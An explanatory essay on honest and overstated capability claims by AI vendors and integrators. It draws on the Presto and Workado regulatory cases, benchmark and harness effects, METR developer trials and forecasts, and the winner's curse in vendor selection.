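# Honest Capability Claims by AI Vendors and Integrators, and the Cost of Overpromising

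## What a capability claim is and who makes it

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can do a given task, to some standard, under some conditions. Companies that sell AI make these claims to buyers, who act on them by signing contracts, redesigning work around the product and sometimes letting staff go. Few buyers can test a claim properly before they pay, because a fair test needs their own cases and staff, so they rely heavily on the seller's word. Regulators and researchers have taken up the subject in recent years, mostly under the name "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

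Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold drive-thru chains an order-taking product called Presto Voice. Entrepreneur reported that Presto told clients such as Del Taco, Carl's Jr. and Checkers that the technology would take orders and free workers to prepare food. Presto went further with investors, telling them that Presto Voice "eliminat[es] human order taking" and that more than 95% of orders went through with "non-intervention". *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Presto neither admitted nor denied. The SEC found that, in the first version to run on Presto's own speech recognition, software turned the customer's words into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. Presto's 95% figure was the share of orders in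 which restaurant staff did not have to step in.

That count had some use for a restaurant manager, who wants the crew to stay at the grill, because off-site workers serve that purpose as well as software does. It was badly misleading for an investor, who wants to know whether Presto can add a thousand restaurants without hiring people to type in the orders. One analyst who covered the stock had taken the count to mean orders that no human touched.

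### From a benchmark score to a staffing plan

A capability claim can pass through four kinds of company. The developer trains the underlying AI model. The vendor sells a product built on a model, its own or another company's. The integrator, a consultancy or contractor, fits the product into a client's work. The deployer uses it on real cases. One firm can hold several of these roles. In Presto's early deployments, Hi Auto owned and ran the speech technology. Presto licensed it, sold it under the Presto name and led the integration, and the restaurants deployed it. Relying on data from Hi Auto that it had not checked, Presto reported that its largest customer's restaurants completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically. The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help Hi Auto's technology needed to reach that level.

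With general-purpose models, a claim often starts as a score on a benchmark, a standard test used to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 model, opens by describing the model as state-of-the-art on professional work. Much further down, OpenAI lists a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work. The claim and the score are consistent because the best rival listed scored 31.4%, but Astra still missed more than half the marks. OpenAI also notes that its scores are the highest at any effort setting and that output in ChatGPT may differ slightly. Vendors add their own claims at this stage too. In the same announcement, an executive of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, praises Astra's "state-of-the-art performance on our internal testing benchmark" but gives no number.

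A test score can overstate how well a customer service agent will work for a buyer. In tau-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent has to change a flight or process a return while following company policy, and a second AI model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. These models gave all their details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake.

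Suppose a vendor turns the higher figure into "resolves more than three in four customer requests", and an integrator uses it to plan staffing for a client with 10,000 requests a month. The plan leaves 2,220 requests for staff. If the client's customers behave like the participants in the experiment, staff will face 3,640, or 64% more than planned. Even that assumes the agent recognises each of its failures and passes it on. The 63.6% figure is also a poor basis for a staffing plan, because the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, and they all used one agent built on GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed.

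Some deployers have found that AI fell short of their expectations after they reorganised their staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human service agents again in 2025, and its chief executive conceded that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short of expectations. Bussewitz (2026) reports both cases in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...* and adds that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. Neither case shows who overstated the AI's capabilities, since a deployer can adopt a staffing plan that goes beyond anything a vendor promised.

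### The parts of a complete claim

A claim stays useful along this route only if whoever repeats it also states its conditions. A complete claim specifies the system and its version, the task, the kind of case, the conditions, the measure, the uncertainty and the date.

Version and date matter because sellers change the technology sold under a product name. "Presto Voice" meant Hi Auto's technology until September 2022. After that it could also mean Presto's own, and from June 2023 a few restaurants tried a third system that could finish some orders without help. A buyer could learn little about one of these systems from a figure for another.

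Test conditions can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model navigates unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra using its own harness, the software that passes a model its task and carries out its moves. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports the same model's score under the benchmark's standard harness. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use and does not target the test. That may well be right, but the results still show a buyer who plans to use a third harness that the choice of harness can change the score by 37 points.

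It is easy to lose track of which kind of case a score covers, because people still trust the score when someone applies it to other kinds. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese counterpart to tau-bench, criticises the original for centring on English and the existing versions in other languages for being mostly machine translations, which makes their conversations unnatural. It also finds that the original includes tasks no agent can solve and combines scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are.

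The measure of success deserves the most suspicion. The automatic check in tau-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one. When Zhou and colleagues asked the human customers for their own verdict, they judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can misjudge success too, since they may be happy to receive a refund that policy forbids. But the success rate clearly depends on who judges it. With a sample of 451 conversations, the 63.6% also has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, which doesn't account for any differences between these tasks and a particular company's.

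Presto's "eliminates human order taking" contains almost none of this. With facts that Presto disclosed in late 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation, a fuller version would run roughly as follows:

In December 2023, Presto Voice transcribed customers' spoken orders at drive-thrus that used Presto's own speech recognition. Off-site workers entered every order at most of these restaurants, which had the original version, and about 70% of orders at the few piloting a newer version. Restaurant staff did not need to step in on 85% of orders on average, and only certain restaurants reached 95%.

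To complete its claim, Presto would have to add the number of orders behind each figure, how much the figures varied between restaurants, and the share of orders that were correct. A restaurant chain could use the fuller claim for planning, though it would make a poor advertisement.

### Five kinds of claim

Claims also differ in what they are about, and good evidence for one kind may do nothing for another.

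The most basic capability claim is that a product uses AI at all. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms. The FTC (2026) had alleged that the firms deceived customers with false claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service, which they sold as AI-powered. The firms will pay $930,000 in total.

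A performance claim is about how well the system does its task. Presto advertised speech recognition "with over 94% accuracy even in noisy environments", but the 94% could refer to words, menu items or whole orders. If it refers to menu items and errors are independent, the software would get a four-item order entirely right only about 78% of the time.

An autonomy claim, such as "eliminates human order taking," concerns how far the system works without people. Sellers and testers both tend to treat performance as evidence of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, distinguishes how far an agent acts without its user from how well it scores on benchmarks, but notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks anyway. Presto's internal messages show why the two need separate evidence. One executive wrote in January 2022 that with humans in the loop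 accuracy was "not a major concern" and could reach 95% or more, which means the product could be accurate because it was not autonomous.

Sellers also make claims about what the buyer will gain, such as money, time or sales. Gartner (2025), a technology research firm, surveyed marketing-technology leaders, and 45% of those piloting or using AI agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the business performance they had been led to expect. Half of the leaders surveyed also said that their own organisations lacked the technical and data foundations for agents, which probably explains some of the disappointment. A gain depends on the buyer's data, staff and prices as well as on the product, and the seller controls only the product. Buyers can also mistake a measure of the product for a gain to their business. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 47% less time per task in a simulation of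 computer work, but the comparison is with OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, not with an employee.

Claims about the future are the hardest to check because no test can yet contradict them. Gartner (2026) warned in May that vendors who promised end-to-end autonomous supply-chain planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible. By its standard, software would have to generate the plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention, which most products on sale did not do. Gartner's warning was also a forecast, from a firm that sells advice on such purchases, but it included a date and a definition, so others can check it later.

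### Overclaims, underclaims and washing

An overclaim is a capability claim stronger than the seller's evidence supports, whether or not the seller knows it. Presto overclaimed both knowingly and unknowingly. Its executives knew that off-site workers entered the orders for its own system, and in January 2023 one of them objected internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto used the same slogan for the Hi Auto units without enough information to judge whether it was true.

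An underclaim is a capability claim weaker than the evidence supports. It can come from the same kind of testing error. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with real people, probably because the models struggled to follow the role-playing instructions. A vendor who had the human results but quoted one of these lower figures would be underclaiming, and a client who believed it would keep people on work that the system could do.

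AI washing means exaggerating or inventing the use or powers of AI in a product or company. The scholarly literature mostly starts from that idea and adds to it. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists six practices: claiming AI where there is none, overstating a system's autonomy or accuracy, using words such as "intelligent" without technical detail, adding a token AI feature that changes nothing, keeping quiet about limits and human helpers, and publishing ethics pledges with no policy behind them. The list is a useful catalogue, and Presto fits at least two of its entries, but it is too broad as a definition. Calling a product "smart" is usually puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, which the law tends to tolerate. A token feature may do exactly what the seller said it would. An empty ethics pledge misleads people about how a company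 behaves, which is serious, but the company's statements about what the system can do may all be accurate.

Finance researchers study AI claims through company disclosures. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes AI washing as a deliberate practice in which talk about AI grows faster than verifiable investment in it. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of Chinese firms, also examines disclosure that does not match real spending, and attributes the mismatch to outsiders' limited ability to check technical claims. That explanation seems right, but comparing talk with investment is a less reliable test of honesty. A vendor that builds on another company's model can spend little on AI research and still describe its product accurately, while a heavy spender can overclaim. A gap between talk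 and investment is a reason to look harder at a company, but it cannot show that a particular claim is false, let alone deliberately so.

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) extend the term to companies that hide their use of AI, which they call "deceptive denial" as opposed to "deceptive boasting". In their experiment, 401 Americans read about a fictitious health insurer whose cover had disappointed them. Participants judged an insurer that falsely denied using AI more harshly than one that truthfully said it used none, but they judged an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI no more harshly than one whose claim was true. The scenario involves a consumer with a grievance against an insurer, so we can learn little from it about a business that has paid for a tool that does not work. Hiding AI from the people it affects is a separate wrong from understating its capability,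 since the company may say nothing about how capable the system is.

"AI washing" has also picked up an unrelated meaning. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used it to describe companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

Agent washing is the narrower practice of selling ordinary automation or a chatbot as an autonomous agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. Gartner (2025) described vendors who rebranded assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed routine) without adding substantial agentic capabilities, and estimated that only about 130 vendors sold genuine agents. A year later it found the same relabelling in supply-chain planning, where most "agentic" features interpreted questions, made recommendations or held a conversation, but did little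 to change how planners made decisions. The relabelled product may still be a sensible purchase, since conventional automation suits simple, repetitive work. Relabelling becomes a problem when a buyer believes the label and reassigns the people who were making the decisions.

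## When a capability claim is honest

For a capability claim to be honest, the seller must believe it and have evidence as strong as its wording, and the version that reaches buyers must not mislead them about how the product will handle the work they plan to give it. Checking for false sentences is not enough, because a seller can relabel a chatbot as an agent without writing one.

A seller whose claim fails the first test is lying. Based on the SEC's findings, Presto lied about its own speech recognition, because its executives knew that off-site workers entered the orders. A claim that fails only the second test is unsupported. The seller believes it, and it may be true, but nobody has checked it properly. Presto was in roughly that position with the Hi Auto units. A claim that passes both and fails the third is a misleading truth. Presto's count of orders that needed no help from restaurant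 staff could have been exact, and an investor would still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

A claim that software is "98% accurate" implies that somebody measured its accuracy, and the buyer relies on that measurement. A seller who has not measured it has misdescribed the evidence, even if the seller sincerely believes the claim and the software turns out to be excellent. It is fair to judge a sincere seller as careless, which is a lesser fault than dishonesty, but the claim still misdescribes the evidence.

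The belief test is awkward to apply to a company because its employees know different things. An engineer may know that a product fails on handwritten forms while a salesperson, unaware of this, promises that it reads them. If only the salesperson's belief counted, a company could pass the test by keeping its sales staff ignorant. It makes more sense to treat the company as knowing whatever the people responsible for the product know.

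The tests can't be applied to puffery such as "the assistant your team will love", which names no task or standard and so can't be contradicted by any result. The boundary between puffery and a capability claim is blurry, but a rough check is whether a buyer could plan work around the words. A clinic might drop its second reader of X-rays because a seller described a product as "human-level", so the seller should give the clinic evidence for the phrase, even though it sounds like puffery.

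Some claims pass all three tests and still turn out to be false. A seller who tests a product carefully and always quotes a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time will still be wrong about one time in twenty. This is sincere error, which honesty can't prevent. But if the company leaves the claim on its website after its staff learn that the product does worse, it is lying.

### Workado's 98%

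Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI Content Detector, which labels text as human-written or AI-generated, as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the claim as covering all types of text from programs like ChatGPT and Claude. Workado also told customers that it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. Independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general, non-academic text, which the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau compared to a coin toss.

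Domain shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used on. A detector of AI-written text learns from labelled examples which features of wording go with human or AI authors. Suppose students write uneven sentences and AI programs write smooth ones. A detector trained on essays can then do very well by treating smoothness as a sign of AI. Professional marketing copy is smooth whoever wrote it, so smoothness no longer indicates AI, but the detector still labels every text and the user sees nothing unusual.

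The FTC did not need to prove that anyone at Workado had lied. It alleged that the 98% claim was "false, misleading, or non-substantiated", and any one of those was enough. By the FTC's account, Workado clearly failed the evidence test because it lacked competent and reliable evidence that the detector could reach 98% across many types of text. It is harder to judge what Workado's staff believed. The statement about blog posts and Wikipedia is the more damaging one on that question, because a company normally knows what its model was trained on, although a vendor that licensed the model from someone else might not. Workado would have failed the third test even if the detector scored 98% on essays, because its customers were not buying it to check essays.

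Workado settled under an order that bars it from making any claim about how well its AI-detection products work unless the claim is not misleading and Workado has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. Workado must also keep the evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and in each of the next three years. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. The FTC approved it 3–0 after receiving two public comments.

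Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the settlement required no payment, though each future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. It also warns that the standard for "competent and reliable" evidence about AI performance is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The order's terms closely follow the second and third tests, and none of the terms depends on what Workado believed.

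### What a flag is worth

Suppose a magazine editor runs 10,000 submissions through an AI-text detector. AI wrote 500 of them (5%) and humans wrote the other 9,500, and the detector has the same error rate on both kinds.

At 98% accuracy, the detector flags 490 of the AI texts and 190 of the human ones, so about 28% of its flags fall on people who wrote their own work. At 53%, it flags 265 AI texts and 4,465 human ones, so about 94% of its flags are wrong. An editor who picked submissions at random would accuse an innocent writer 95% of the time, so at 53% accuracy the detector is barely better than chance.

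If *p* is the share of texts that AI wrote and *a* is the accuracy, then:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

The result depends heavily on *p*. Human texts outnumber AI texts by 19 to 1 in the editor's pile, so a small error rate among them produces many false accusations. If AI had written half the submissions, only 2% of the 98% detector's flags would be wrong. The same true figure can serve one buyer well and badly mislead another who takes "98% accurate" to mean that 98% of the texts it flags are AI-written.

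Accuracy is also a poor headline figure because a program that labelled every text "human" would score 95% on the editor's pile without detecting anything.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal errors. The FTC's analysis gives the 53% for non-academic AI-generated text, so the figure doesn't show how often the detector flagged human writers. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of them, the editor would have 265 correct flags and 190 false ones, so about 42% would be wrong instead of 94%. It would also miss nearly half of the AI texts. A seller cannot know what share of each buyer's texts AI wrote, but it can publish both error rates so that the buyer can calculate how many flags are likely to be wrong.

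### How true scores mislead

Workado's figure was wrong for the texts its customers had. Other figures are correct and still leave the buyer with a false picture.

Some scores come from contaminated tests, meaning that the model saw the questions, or near copies of them, in training. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that delivers web pages, as quickly as they could. Those using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that few programmers spend their days on such tasks, and that the model had probably trained on a great deal of similar code. Nobody cheated in the trial, but a vendor who quoted the 56% to a bank with thirty-year-old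 software would be telling it very little about how much faster its own programmers would work.

Test designers can also choose questions that make AI look worse. The University of Sydney (2026) describes how nearly 1,000 experts built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 graduate-level questions. They tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right, which partly explains the low scores in the first months.

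High rankings mislead when the buyer's work differs from what the ranking measures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A vendor can truthfully say that its product runs on the top-ranked model. If a buyer takes this to mean that the product is as good as an employee, Epoch's results contradict that conclusion, at least for Epoch's kind of work.

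In a demonstration, the seller chooses the case and often which attempt to show. Suppose an agent completes a task 30% of the time. If the vendor records ten attempts, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean recording (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The recording would be genuine, but a viewer who took it as typical would think the agent about three times as reliable as it is. Hidden human labour, as at Presto, creates a similar problem because the score measures the software and the workers together.

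Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between doing a task correctly once and doing it correctly every time. They repeatedly gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given several tries, they got at least one right answer in every family. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five averaged 86%, and some of the smaller models scored below 20%.

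The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so the exam collects known weak spots, and these figures do not mean that the best models fail 14% of easy office tasks. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which shows why a buyer should ask how a system's failures are distributed. An accounts department told that a system gets 97% of invoices correct needs to know whether the other 3% always come from the same supplier. If they do, staff can process that supplier's invoices by hand, but if the errors are unpredictable, someone has to check every invoice.

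### Why a satisfied customer is weak evidence

Buyers often trust customers' experience with a product more than any score. A trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, shows how badly users can misjudge a product's benefit. Becker and colleagues paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source software projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in the first half of 2025.

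Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. The range of plausible values ran from 2% to 39% slower, so even the most favourable value was a slowdown. The researchers also asked outside experts, and economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time while machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

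The developers' forecasts of how long a job would take correlated reasonably well with the time it took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They misjudged only what the AI contributed, probably because nobody does the same job both with and without the tool. A testimonial therefore compares what happened with a guess about what would have happened. Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for speed.

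The first trial's sixteen developers were working on code they knew intimately, so its results don't show how AI affects developers in general, as Becker and colleagues warned. The tools have also improved a great deal since then. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR said neither result was reliable. Many developers would no longer take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers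 up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found people citing the result without those caveats, as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The number is real, but it describes ten people, the range includes zero, and the researchers had rejected it as a measure. A vendor who used it would be making an unsupported claim, though the true boost might be higher. Anyone who cites the older result, a 19% slowdown, as a fact about today's tools is underclaiming.

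METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual, for a project that hardly needed one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. The sample is skewed, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

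Users can be right to like AI tools, and there is independent evidence of large gains. Epoch AI studied contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found a small but growing share of days on which one engineer produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This is also an estimate, made by three AI models about staff working on their employer's own AI product, but it is at least based on the work itself. A testimonial is good evidence that a customer wants to keep the product but poor evidence for a figure such as "saved us 40%", partly because the vendor chose which customer to ask.

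### Updates, setups, secrets and forecasts

The three tests give clear answers when a system stays still and the evidence is open. Often neither is the case.

Suppose a vendor tests its product carefully in March, and in June the developer replaces the underlying model. The March figure now describes a system that nobody can buy. It isn't a safe cautious estimate for the new one, because a model that is probably better on average may still be worse at the one task a particular client bought the product for. The vendor should either date the figure and name the version, or rerun the test. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about trials that measure how AI affects people's work, and list versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging remedies. A vendor can do the same on a small scale by running a fixed set of test cases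 after every change. If the developer changes the model without telling the vendor, the vendor's mistake is sincere at first, but it becomes harder to excuse once the vendor knows that such changes happen and still does not check.

Other claims hold only with the vendor's own setup. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, so neither score measures the model's ability alone. The honesty of quoting a score depends on whether the buyer will get the setup that produced it. If the vendor sells the harness along with the model, quoting the score from that harness is fair, and the lower score may describe something that no customer will use. If customers have to build their own harness, the vendor should say so. It should also say when its best engineers spent several weeks tuning a system that a client's staff are supposed to maintain after two days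 of training. Conversely, Becker and colleagues note that better prompting or tuning to the developers' projects might have turned the slowdown in their trial into a speedup.

A seller may also have good evidence but refuse to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose this and did so, adding that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A claim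 like this can pass the evidence test because an independent group has seen the material. Most vendors offer less than this, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement, which they would not have to do to the same extent with a published test.

A seller can support a forecast with evidence, such as a trend or a record of past predictions, even though the result isn't known yet. The seller should also believe the forecast as confidently as it states it, and the buyer must be able to tell that it is a forecast. For example, it is false to say "The agent handles refunds" if that feature is due next spring.

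Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizons is an example of honest forecasting. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. On January 14, 2026, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That day, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote publicly that the forecast already looked much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but 27 hours is well within Cotra's original range. A buyer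 could have used the forecast sensibly throughout the year because it gave a date, a measure and a range.

### How long "AI cannot do this" stays true

When consultants and software vendors tell clients what AI cannot do, they are also making capability claims, and these need a date even more than boasts do. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January 2026, the evidence supported an integrator who told a client that AI would fail more often than not at an eight-hour programming job. By March the advice was probably wrong, and by November it was out of date for tasks with checkable answers. A client that signed a two-year contract for human programmers because of this advice would have based it on a limit that lasted a few weeks.

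The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated human times. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong.

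A true time horizon can also mislead. A vendor who advertises that its agent "works for 27 hours on its own" presents the time a person would need for a task as the agent's running time, and omits that the agent fails half of such tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges objections, including that the index behind these estimates may not be the ideal measure and that some internal tasks may have been impossible. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a client with messy work.

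It is harder to show that a system can't do a task than to show that it can. One success shows that the system can do the task at least sometimes, whereas a failed test shows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that version. So a careful seller would say "in our tests, this version failed on 14 of 20 of your contracts" rather than "AI can't read contracts". A seller can also guarantee less than its system can do without underclaiming. "We guarantee results on contracts of up to 50 pages" states what the seller commits to, and a seller who expects good results on longer contracts can add that.

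Limits on tasks that call for judgement may last longer, because developers find it harder to train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, so an adviser who relies on those failures in late 2026 should plan to rerun the tests within months.

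## Why sellers overpromise, even without lying

A buyer who compares several honest sellers and picks the best promise will usually pick one that is too optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions in which bidders guess what an object is worth. The highest bidder wins, and often pays more than the object's value. Something similar can happen when a hospital or bank chooses among AI vendors by the accuracy they promise.

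Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* describes how overpromising arises in bids for software contracts, where the promise is a price. Firms vary in how optimistic their cost estimates are, and those that underestimate most are likelier to make the lowest bids. Clients tend to choose among the lowest bids, so the winners tend to be among the most optimistic firms. This bias grows with the number of bidders and the uncertainty about the cost.

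The safest of these premises is that estimates are noisy. For *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes*, Jørgensen asked outsourcing companies to bid for the same program. Bids for the full version, which had a 27-page specification, ran from $2,000 to $37,000, and no company mentioned ready-made components that could explain a very low price. Some of that spread probably reflects pricing strategy rather than error, but pricing strategy is very unlikely to explain all of it.

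Few buyers look only at the headline promise, so the premise about them is weaker. But the argument requires only that a better promise raise a seller's chance of winning.

Sellers could cancel the effect by promising less when they face more rivals, as economic theory advises. But bidding managers commonly told Jørgensen that they bid as usual or more aggressively. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (2013), Jørgensen also found that software providers had little awareness of the effect.

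### How large the winner's mistake is

Jørgensen (2013), in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for how far the chosen bidder is likely to have underestimated the work:

expected underestimate = (1 − ρ · σ_actual / σ_estimated) × (1 − w)

- ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, which shows how closely the estimates track the work that jobs really take.
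- σ_actual and σ_estimated are the standard deviations of actual and estimated effort. A standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their average.
- w is the chosen bidder's estimate divided by the average estimate of all bidders, so it falls as the client puts more weight on a low price.

The product ρ · σ_actual / σ_estimated is the fraction of a low estimate's discount that reflects a real saving. If it equals 1, a firm that estimates less work will, on average, need that much less, so the expected underestimate is zero. If it equals 0, the whole discount is estimation error.

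In Jørgensen's example, ρ is 0.6, estimates vary twice as much as actual effort (a ratio of 0.5), and the client picks a bid at half the average (w = 0.5). The formula gives (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

Suppose the average estimate is 1,000 hours and the winner's is 500. The formula implies that the winner will need about 850 hours, 350 more than it budgeted. That shortfall is 35% of the average estimate but 70% of the winner's own budget.

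The example assumes the bidders are right on average. If they generally estimate 30% too low, Jørgensen adds that to the 35% and expects an underestimate of 65%. Jørgensen tested the formula on real-world data and reports that it predicted the overruns quite accurately.

In a field study, Jørgensen invited 35 firms to make fixed-price bids for one project and hired four of them to build the same software. The three firms chosen with some weight on price overran their costs by 130% to 174%, while the firm chosen mainly for competence overran by 15%. The firms bore the overruns because prices were fixed, but the cheapest firm delivered the poorest software, and the lower the bid, the more effort the client had to put into support and monitoring. The firm chosen mainly for competence charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest one. Four firms are too few to establish a rate, but the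 pattern matches the formula's prediction.

### From prices to accuracy

The same reasoning applies to accuracy claims. Suppose several vendors sell systems that are all 80% accurate on a buyer's work. Each vendor tests its own system honestly, and the results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what testing on 64 cases would give. The buyer picks the highest figure. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a table of how much the best-looking of several equal options is overestimated on average. The last column below applies it to the vendors.

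| Vendors compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average winning claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 88% |

With ten vendors, a buyer who believes the winning claim will plan for about 1,230 errors in every 10,000 cases and get 2,000, even though no vendor has lied or used a biased test.

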